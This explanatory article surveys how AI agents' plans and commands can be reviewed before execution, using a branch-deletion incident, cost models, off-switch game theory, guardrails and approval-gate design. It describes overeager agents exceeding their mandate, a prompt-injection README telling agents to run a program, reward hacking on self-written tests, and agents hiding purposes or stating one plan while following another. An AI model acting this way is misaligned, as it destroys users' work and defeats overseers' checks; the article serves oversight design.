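# Reviewing an AI system's plans before they are carried out

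## Where a check can act between an AI's plan and its consequences

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by running commands, sending messages or making payments. After an agent decides on a step, a person or another program can review it and stop it before it takes effect. The interval for doing so is sometimes long but often very short. Developers use it in several ways. For example, they may ask the user for permission or run the work in a form that someone can later undo.

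*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes an incident from the company's internal log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository, and most teams keep some branches on each programmer's own machine and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only local branches. Suppose, going slightly beyond Anthropic's account, that the deletion succeeds and that some days later two colleagues find unfinished work missing.

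### From objective to consequence

Six links connect the request to the loss: objective, reasoning, plan, proposed action, execution and consequence. Stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. A plan is the sequence of steps the agent says it intends to take. A proposed action is one specific step that the agent has asked to take but that has not yet run. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps and their results in one task.

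| Link | In the example | What a reviewer could see | What a reviewer could still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | "Clean up old branches" | A request that leaves open which branches, and how old | Everything, with one question to the user |
| Reasoning | The agent takes "branches" to include the server | The stated reasoning, if the product shows it | The misreading, before it shapes a plan |
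| Plan | List, match by pattern, delete | The approach and its scope, but no branch names yet | The whole approach |
| Proposed action | One delete command | The exact command and its targets | This deletion |
| Execution | Branches disappear one after another | Output as it arrives | Deletions that have not yet run |
| Consequence | Colleagues miss their work | The full trajectory | Permanent loss, if a copy survives |

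Reading down the table, the reviewer gains detail and loses options.

A problem caught in an AI's reasoning leaves nothing to undo, because a thought changes nothing outside the model. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced the pattern of alternating reasoning with actions, defines a thought as a step in language that "does not affect the external environment". But the full reasoning is not always available to read. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) shows that the program on the user's machine receives the reasoning of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a short summary and an encrypted block. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a reader can predict or detect a given behaviour from stated reasoning. A summary may well reduce it by omitting a detail the reader needs, such as a sentence about a shared server.

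A reviewer who checks the proposed action sees the exact command, but this helps only if the reviewer knows what the command does. In Git, a version-control system, `git branch -d` will not delete a branch whose work has not reached another branch, while `-D` skips that test. Adding `-r` removes only the local record of a branch on the server, and the next fetch normally restores the record. Deleting the branch on the server takes a different command. Git can also list the branches that are safe to delete because the current branch already contains all their work, but an agent that selects branches by a name pattern has not checked this.

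After the deletion has run, the branch can be recovered only for a limited time. Git removes a branch's log of past positions along with the branch, and by default it discards entries in other logs after 30 days if their commits are no longer reachable. A colleague who still has a copy of the branch can put it back on the server, but one who returns from a long leave to a new laptop may have no copy to restore.

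In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the step where the fault entered. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom came after a further 67% of the run. In 72% of the failed runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The annotator was an AI model and most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, so the percentages may not carry over to coding work. Still, the pattern favours placing checks near the objective and the plan, and having reviewers read the evidence already in the trajectory. Returning the agent's own state to the point before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have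 followed again.

### Reviewing a whole plan and reviewing one action

Many agents never have a complete plan to show. In the loop that Bolin describes, the model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the text the model receives and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before the user's next turn. Codex has a plan, but it is a list that the model can update through one of its tools, and no step in the loop compares a command with that list. In the branch example, the agent could not have named the branches in advance because it had to list them first.

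The time available for a check varies widely. A written plan can wait for minutes or overnight while a person reads it. A single command can start milliseconds after the model issues it, unless there is an approval gate (a point at which execution stops until a person or another model approves). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of work in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts to when it next stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A person supervising the agent therefore has less than a minute to watch a typical stretch, and much more work to follow in the longest ones.

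Some products have the agent write a plan when its usual loop would not produce one. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Permission modes*, describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, while source edits ordinarily stay blocked until the user approves. The user then chooses whether to review each later edit or leave the remaining decisions to an automatic reviewer. Approving the plan is therefore separate from approving the actions.

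Reviewing a plan and checking individual actions also catch different problems. The line "delete stale branches on the server" in a plan would have exposed the misreading before the agent had chosen any targets. Someone who sees only the deletion of the fourteenth branch, after approving thirteen like it, can see the exact branch name but has little reason to reconsider the scope of the task. However, if a colleague adds new work to a branch after the plan is approved but before the branch is deleted, only a check of the deletion itself, against the current state of the repository, can reveal the change.

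People seem to review plans and single actions differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. The gap doesn't measure how much harm each kind of review prevents. Users reject plans because they want a different design, most single commands are harmless, and some approvals reflect approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many requests.

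### When the review happens, and how it can err

Review is synchronous when the action must wait for it, and asynchronous when it happens while or after the action runs. For file edits, Anthropic lets users either approve each edit before the agent makes it or read the changes afterwards. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let every action through without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works tolerably well for edits to a file with a saved history, but a delete command has usually finished before anyone has read it.

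Both kinds of reviewer make two types of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer lets through. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it stops. These rates have different denominators, which matters when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and a reviewer has a miss rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 5%. It misses two harmful actions and stops eight, but it also stops about 50 harmless ones, so roughly six in every seven blocks are mistakes. If the reviewer is asynchronous, even the eight correct detections may help little, because the branches are already gone.

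### What someone can take back

How much a late detection is worth depends on whether the effect is reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a formal definition. Write exec(*a*) for the change that an action *a* makes to the world, and id for no change at all. The action is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

meaning that doing *a* and then its inverse leaves the world exactly as it was. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leaves the world in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such remedy exists or the remedy costs too much. The scheme comes from database research of the 1980s on "sagas", long transactions that a system unwinds step by step when one part fails.

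*Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies clearing a draft text field as reversible, a mistaken notification as compensable because the sender can follow it with a cancellation, and a completed financial settlement as irreversible. The classification of the notification is open to dispute. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible even where the sender can delete the message, because the readers still know what they read. The disagreement is about whether an action's effects include only changes to the mailbox or also what people have learned and done in the meantime.

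Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Restoring a deleted branch can fail any of these requirements. There may be no copy, the agent may have permission to delete branches on the server but not to recreate them, or a contractor may have found the branch gone and started the work again. In that last case, rollback, which restores the state that existed before an action, can do further damage by erasing the contractor's newer work.

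Sorting actions into these classes takes judgement. When one of the two authors rated a sample of tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the label in their draft registry. Anthropic had its Claude model classify almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the sorting can be made reliable, holding only irreversible actions for careful review would interrupt very little work.

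### Four designs

With human approval, the user reads the plan or a delete command and answers yes or no before the AI carries it out. The user knows what the original request meant, which no other reviewer does. The weakness is that the user has to concentrate again on every approval request.

An AI reviewer is a second model that judges each proposed action or reads the agent's stated reasoning. It can examine thousands of commands without fatigue, but it may have no more information than the agent about whether "branches" included the server.

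A tripwire is a preset condition that automatically halts the agent when it is met. In the example, a developer might choose "any command that deletes more than five branches". Claude Code has a tripwire based on the agent's behaviour. If its AI reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program pauses automatic approval and goes back to asking the user.

Some errors will get past every reviewer, and staged or reversible execution limits the damage they do. Staged execution means carrying out a plan in limited steps, with a check before each larger step. For example, the agent deletes one branch, waits for complaints and only then deletes ten. In reversible execution, the agent first saves a copy of every branch so that the deletions can be undone.

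A sandbox works alongside all of these checks. It is a restricted environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach, even after they are approved. The command to delete branches on the server would have failed in a sandbox with no network access, no matter who approved it.

### Four sources of harm

The same delete command can have quite different causes, and the cause affects which link in the chain gives it away. Anthropic distinguishes four.

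An overeager action is a step meant to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent that understands its task may decide that the server needs tidying too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, because an agent can finish the task competently and still do damage on the way. Three of the four coding agents it tested with the same tidy-up request destroyed an old settings file. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets the boundary at the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. It scores how far the agent exceeded the mandate separately from how serious and how reversible the result was. Deleting an empty branch may therefore exceed the mandate as much as deleting one with a month's work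 in it, even though the second result is more serious.

Overeager actions are common on tasks designed to elicit them. *SNARE* (2026) used harmless requests of this kind and found overeager actions in 19.51% of runs across four coding agents and five models. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the rate in ordinary work. Explicit limits seem to reduce overeager actions greatly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a benchmark in which Claude Code's overeager rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the statement of authorised scope was removed from the prompt. In the branch example, the user could have added the missing words, "only on my machine", when stating the objective, before any review began.

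An agent makes an honest mistake when it has a fact wrong, such as believing that a colleague's branch is its own or that a shared system is a test copy. Its reasoning may then seem sensible, so a reviewer needs independent information about ownership to notice the error. The line between an honest mistake and overeagerness is not sharp. In its log, Anthropic attributes a deletion of branches on a server to a misinterpreted instruction but still classifies it as overeager.

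Outsiders can also plant instructions in material that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, describes a user who asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. The project's introductory file contains a sentence, addressed to AI systems, telling them to download and run a program. The user's request and any plan the agent writes before opening the file are harmless. Approving that plan offers no protection, because the harmful step is added only after the agent reads the file. Reviewing the download command before it runs can still stop the attack.

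The remaining source is a model with aims of its own, which might delete a branch because the work on it gets in the way. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. Such a model has a reason to leave its purpose out of its stated reasoning. If it does, a reviewer who checks actions may still stop the deletion because it is destructive. If the action looks routine but the reasoning reveals the purpose, only a reviewer who reads the reasoning will notice.

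## When waiting for a review is worth its cost, in theory

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener considered machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete. He concluded that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

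Wiener treats human control as feedback, in which a person sees what is happening and corrects it. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. The power to stop a machine is also not enough, because the person has to know when to use it. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the body sends no signal about its position. The delay in finding out when to stop a machine can be long. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory sets the factory to maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

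An approval gate removes the problem of speed by making the machine wait, and a written plan or proposed command gives the reviewer some of the missing data. But waiting delays the work, and the reviewer may still misjudge the plan.

### A condition for reviewing first

Suppose an agent proposes an action that will cause harm with probability *p*. Let *H* be the size of the harm and *r* the share of it that someone can undo later. If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*H*.

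Now add a reviewer with miss rate *m* and false-block rate *f*. A harmful action gets past the reviewer with probability *m*, so the expected loss from harm falls to *pm*(1 − *r*)*H*. The delay costs *c* whatever the answer is. With probability (1 − *p*)*f* the reviewer stops a harmless action, and the user loses *B*, the benefit it would have brought. Reviewing first is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is greater than these two costs:

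*p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*)*H* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

This example uses illustrative values of *p* = 0.001, *H* = $50,000 and *c* = $1, and assumes for now that the reviewer never blocks a harmless action. The reviewer's catch rate is 13.6%, which is how often human testers stopped a planted dangerous command in a study that Anthropic reports. The table gives the expected harm that one review prevents, for this reviewer and two better ones.

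| Share of harm that someone can undo | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.80 | $25.00 | $50.00 |
| 90% | $0.68 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 99% | $0.07 | $0.25 | $0.50 |

If the harm can't be undone (top row), a review that costs $1 is worth having even with the weak reviewer. In that case, catching just over 2% of harmful actions is enough to justify the delay. If the harm can be undone (bottom row), the review isn't worth having even with a perfect reviewer.

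False blocks can reverse the result again. With a false-block rate of 5%, the weak reviewer in the top row stops being worthwhile once each false block costs the user more than about $116. A false block costs almost nothing when an agent is deleting old branches, since the deletion can wait until tomorrow, but it might cost thousands of dollars when an agent is restoring a crashed payment system.

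*r* depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Better backups and quicker detection both raise it, which reduces the value of reviewing first. Repairs also take time and resources, so a careful estimate would count less of the harm as undone.

The condition weighs each action alone, as if errors never spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) drops that assumption. Let *a* be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, *h* the expected harm from one such action, *c*ᵣ the cost of reviewing one, and β the rate at which errors spread through unreviewed work. The expected cost per action is then

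(1 − *a*)*c*ᵣ + *ah*(1 + β*a*).

If errors do not spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review every action when the harm per action, *h*, exceeds the review cost, *c*ᵣ, and to review none otherwise. If errors spread and *h* is below *c*ᵣ, the total cost is lowest when the share of actions carried out without review is *a*\* = (*c*ᵣ − *h*)/(2β*h*), provided this lies between 0 and 1. In one worked case, the harm per action is a third of the review cost and *a*\* is 0.78, so about a fifth of actions should be reviewed, even though each review, considered alone, costs more than the harm it prevents. The model has no term for harm that a reviewer misses, so the best share would be different with a fallible reviewer.

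Because of approval fatigue, a review that looks harmless on its own can also make more important reviews worse. If frequent or hurried requests lower the quality of review, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns, *m* rises with the number of reviews. Suppose an agent takes 100 irreversible actions and 900 whose harm is 99% reversible, all with the values of *p* and *H* used above. A person who reviews only the 100 catches half of the harmful ones, while a person who reviews all 1,000 catches 13.6%. Adding the 900 reviews prevents about $61 of expected harm from the reversible actions but allows an extra $1,820 from the irreversible ones, not counting the delay. These numbers are invented too, but the effect doesn't depend on their exact values.

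*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is compatible with this condition. It calls approval of every action impossible for agents that carry out long chains of actions, and recommends that developers match oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives practitioners a simpler rule, under which the agent asks a person if any of three conditions holds: its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The cost condition instead multiplies its factors, so an irreversible action with trivial consequences, such as sending a colleague a one-line thank-you, would not need a review. The practitioners' rule is easier to apply because nobody has to quantify harm. But it does not include the reviewer's miss rate, so it can send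 a tired reviewer more requests than they can usefully read.

### Why an uncertain agent gains by asking

A program can force an agent to wait before certain commands, but its programmers cannot list in advance every situation in which the agent should ask, so review often depends on whether the agent chooses to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed when an agent that could bypass human oversight would have a reason to leave it in place.

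Their game has a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. An action that goes ahead is worth *U* to the human, and anything else is worth zero. The robot's aim is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure what *U* is. Write π(*U*) for the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

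Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is zero or more. In that case Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot loses nothing when the human refuses, because a rational human refuses only bad actions.

For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. The expected value of acting without review is 8 − 6 = 2. A perfect reviewer allows the action only when it is good, which raises the value to 8. If a reviewer rejects good actions and approves bad ones at the same error rate *e*, the value is 8 − 14*e*, so review is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below about 43%. With a reviewer who approves every good action and 86.4% of the bad ones, the value is about 2.8.

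This is the cost condition again, since the gain of about 0.8 from that last reviewer equals *p*(1 − *m*)*H* with *p* = 0.2, *m* = 0.864 and *H* = 30, assuming nothing is reversible, there are no false blocks and delay carries no penalty. If the agent's goals match the user's and it estimates the risk correctly, it has a reason to ask exactly when the user would want it to.

The robot's estimate may be wrong, however. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it has nothing to learn by asking, and any chance that the human will mistakenly refuse makes asking a loss. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same in a related model, where deferring to an imperfect human is never the best choice for an agent with no uncertainty. Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with too little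 confidence in its own estimates stops producing useful work, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the reviewer errs or knows less

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch, since the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. They also derive a formula for the general case in which the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

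Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of approval rises with the value of the action, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The gain from waiting grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's answers follow the action's value. It shrinks as the loss from being overruled at random grows. If an exhausted person approves everything and the robot expects the action to be good, both terms are zero, so asking has no effect and any delay makes it a net loss.

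The normal distribution is assumed only for convenience. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

The argument tolerates very little human error if the agent is already confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. By the assistant's estimate, the value of the booking is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking a perfect reviewer has an expected value of 40.5. If the reviewer's error rate is above about 1.2%, the errors outweigh this gain, and the assistant expects to do better by booking without asking.

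Neth distinguishes deferring to the user, which means doing what the answer says, from merely learning the answer, which leaves the agent free to overrule it. At an error rate of 2%, Neth's assistant would be willing to hear the user's opinion but would book the hotel regardless. Whether the agent accepts a "no" therefore depends on its initial beliefs about the user, but the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers would not have to get those beliefs exactly right.

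*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* questions three assumptions of the game: that the human is rational, that asking carries no penalty, and that the game is played only once. Small changes to these assumptions can make avoiding correction optimal for the agent. These results weaken the case for relying on the agent's own incentive to wait. They matter less when the surrounding program enforces an approval gate, because the agent then has to wait whether or not it expects to benefit.

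A gate does not solve the problem of a reviewer who lacks the agent's information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example about deleting files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The agent has code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the agent knows which. The payoffs from running the code are:

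| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits for approval. A user on version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user on version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and approves, so the expected payoff is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. A perfectly rational user makes the best decision available under both policies, but always waiting does worse because the request doesn't tell the user whether the code is old or new.

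If the agent could show the user which code it had, the user would approve only the matching pairs and the payoff would rise to 2. In general, Garber and colleagues show that when an agent can communicate everything it has observed, the human can make every decision without any loss in payoff. Partial communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can lead the agent to wait less often under the best policy. A developer therefore can't assume that adding a one-line explanation to an approval request tells the user enough to decide alone.

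Through repeated interaction, the agent and the human can learn when a question is needed. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model a task in which the agent chooses at every step whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action only when the agent asks and the human is overseeing. They assume that the game has a shared "potential", a single function that changes by the same amount as either player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes behaviour. They also assume that asking is burdensome, and prove that under these assumptions any increase in autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. They treat the assumptions as a specification that designers should build into the rewards, and the theorem does not cover agents that have not been trained this way.

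### Bounding the probability of harm

The cost condition requires a value for *p*, which a reviewer rarely knows. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that calculates an upper bound on the probability and rejects the action if the bound is too high.

They explain the idea with a committee. Each member has a theory of how the world works, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overlook the danger if that member is in the minority. It is safe to use the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, because the true probability cannot be higher. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail uses only those that the evidence supports well enough.

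The system starts with a set of theories and a prior probability for each, which it updates to a posterior probability by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. It then goes down the list from the most probable theory and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. It takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory assigns to the proposed action, and rejects the action if this exceeds a threshold.

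Return to the agent that wants to delete branches, and suppose it has three theories with the following invented numbers.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the agent deletes |
|---|---|---|
| The branches are abandoned | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Some are in use, but colleagues have copies | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| One holds the only copy of current work | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 3.6%. With a threshold of 5%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion. With α = 0.1, the third theory is too improbable to be included, so the bound is 2% and the guardrail also allows the deletion. With α = 0.04, the third theory is included, so the bound is 60% and the guardrail rejects the deletion.

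If the developer sets α below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the theorem's bound holds for every action at every time step. For 95% confidence when the true theory has a prior of 0.1, the developer needs α below 0.005. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from one fixed distribution. After enough data, it is safe to consult only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. This result does not specify how much data is enough, and its independence assumption fails for an agent whose own actions change what it sees next.

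Both results need the true theory to be in the set with a prior above zero. They also need correct posteriors, which take a great deal of computation for any realistic set of theories, and a definition of harm the system can apply. If anyone or anything interferes with the record of past harms, a theory of what the system records will fit the data better than a theory of what happens. Bengio and colleagues list most of these as open problems, along with the chance that an agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

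Their experiment suggests that caution can also reduce an agent's earnings. They simulated a gambling machine with ten arms that "explodes" and ends the game if a payout exceeds a limit, and ran each guardrail for 10,000 games of up to 25 steps. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near one, it rejected almost nothing, and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as the simple weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. At large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true chance of harm was 50%. The theorem shows that a sound bound is possible, but in this small test the bound had no clear practical advantage over the simple weighted average.

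### Making the overseer's approval the objective

The designs described so far add a check to an agent that has its own goals. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed the approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It does not look for actions that lead to good outcomes in ways the overseer cannot follow. In chess, it makes the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if better ones exist.

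In this design, the overseer provides the foresight. The agent's plans can be no better than what both the agent and the overseer can recognise as good, which limits its usefulness. Christiano argues for accepting this limit because it makes mistakes easier to survive. A goal-directed agent given a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction. With this design, an overseer who rates actions carelessly gets careless work, but the agent has no separate goal to defend.

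The overseer's ratings have to reflect the stakes. Suppose an agent believes that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer would instead rate the safe detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, the agent takes the detour, because 0.995 is higher than the 0.99 expected for crossing. Unlike the first set of ratings, these reflect that a collapse is far worse than a few lost minutes.

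Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its behaviour, and it credits each step with the rewards from that step and all later ones. This can teach the model to set up a later reward in ways that no human intended. *MONA* rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The forecast must not depend on what happens afterwards, because that would restore the incentive to set up later rewards.

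In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The *MONA* model scored lower on the reward measured during training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that their agent has no incentive to control future states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a human rater expect better consequences than will follow. The drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for training present-day systems.

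### Objections to reviewing plans in advance

A sincere plan can still be disastrous, so a reviewer has to predict its consequences as well as judge the intentions behind it. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that AI systems ask for approval before any consequential action, and that the human understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits. That may be too much to expect. Farquhar and colleagues recall that the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a mistake. A human reviewer might well have wrongly blocked it.

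A reviewer can still be useful without predicting much. In the worked example, catching one harmful action in fifty was enough to justify review when nothing was reversible. Overman and Bayati give a clearer demonstration in a simulated grid where a trained agent's usual path runs through lava. Their simulated human knew nothing about the goal and, when asked, picked at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. The two still learned to complete the task without any safety violations. This argument is convincing for harm that is visible one step ahead, such as a command that deletes the only copy of a file. It is much weaker for delayed or unfamiliar harm, because the reviewer then has no sound basis for estimating *p* or *H* either. Carrying out the action on a small scale and watching the result may be a better use of the same money.

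Harmless steps can also add up to harm in two ways. First, risk accumulates over repeated actions. Bengio and colleagues point out that an action with a 10% chance of harm, repeated over 25 steps, causes harm with probability of about 93%. Even the 0.1% risk in the worked example reaches 63% over 1,000 actions. Second, steps that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Farquhar and colleagues define the multi-step version of exploiting a reward as one in which at least two of the steps are necessary together and insufficient alone. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder for one task and make the folder public for another, and a reviewer who saw each command separately could reasonably approve both.

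Because small risks add up, the risk of the whole task needs a limit. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 independent actions, each action has to carry a risk below about one in 100,000. Steps can also cause harm in combination, so the reviewer needs to see the plan and the trajectory as well as the current command. The guardrail can in principle account for such combinations, because its estimate of harm may depend on the full history, but predicting how steps interact is harder than judging a single step. The method in *MONA* removes the training incentive to assemble harmful combinations on purpose, but it does not address accidental ones.

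*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that when mistakes are irreparable, an agent cannot in general learn the dangerous cases and gradually stop asking for help. Any method either keeps asking its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the share of steps on which the agent asks can shrink towards zero while the agent remains almost as safe as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same standard of success, in which the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. Because this standard is relative to the mentor, an agent that meets it can still miss dangers that the mentor overlooks.

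The remaining objection is that an agent that expects a review may state one plan and follow another. The off-switch game rules this out by assuming that the robot does exactly what it proposed once the human agrees. *MONA*'s theorem does not rule it out, because an agent that benefits from approval has an incentive to appear to deserve it.

Software can close part of the gap by running only the exact command the reviewer approved, so that the agent cannot substitute a different one. A plan written in ordinary language is harder to enforce, since many commands could count as "tidy up the repository". Enforcement also does not make the agent's explanation true. If the reviewer has to rely on that explanation to predict the consequences, a false one raises the miss rate in the cases where the review was supposed to help. Measuring how often models' stated reasoning leaves out what matters requires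 experiments.

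## Experiments with people who approve agents' plans and actions

The value of making an agent wait for a person's approval depends heavily on how often that person misses harmful actions. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups studied this by having people supervise agents whose mistakes the researchers could check. People missed many of the mistakes, and the number seems to depend on what the approval request showed them and when it appeared.

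### How an approval gate works

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program that checks an agent's requests to use tools before passing them on. An AI model sorts the tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and the user sets a rule for each consequence: allow, ask or never. If several rules apply, the program follows the strictest. The program also asks the user when the model's classification is uncertain. In a test of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The model classifies each tool only from its general description, so it cannot distinguish harmless uses of a versatile tool from dangerous ones.

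After stopping the agent, the gate has to show the person what they are deciding. Yan's prompts describe the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and keep the tool's technical name behind an icon. For the agent about to delete old branches, a comparable prompt would list the branches by name and warn that they are on the shared server.

The action that runs must then be the one the person saw. Banks have the same problem, because a fraudster who can change the payee after the customer approves a payment will receive the money. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this with a rule called dynamic linking. When a customer makes a remote payment that requires full authentication, the bank must show the amount and the payee, and the customer's approval generates a code specific to both. Changing either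 one voids the code, and the bank may accept it only once. The bank must also protect what appears on the customer's screen from tampering, because otherwise the screen could show the right payee while the code approves a payment to the wrong one. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the specified payees.

An approval gate for agents can work the same way. When a user approves deleting fourteen named branches, the program records the exact command and the latest commit on each branch. Just before running the command, it checks whether either has changed. If so, it cancels the approval and asks again. The program has to record the commits because a command's effect depends on the state of the system, whereas the amount and the payee are most of what a customer needs to know about a payment.

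An approval should also expire. The payment code expires when the customer uses it or when the payment changes. The regulation's five-minute limit applies to inactivity in an online account, not to approving a payment. A developer could add a time limit to approvals of an agent's actions, because a user who approved a deletion yesterday may since have learned something that the program cannot check.

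The regulation also lets banks skip the code for remote payments of up to €30, but only while the payments made without one stay within €100 in total or five in a row. A permission rule that allows small actions has no such limit. Adding one would partly address the buildup of small risks over a long task.

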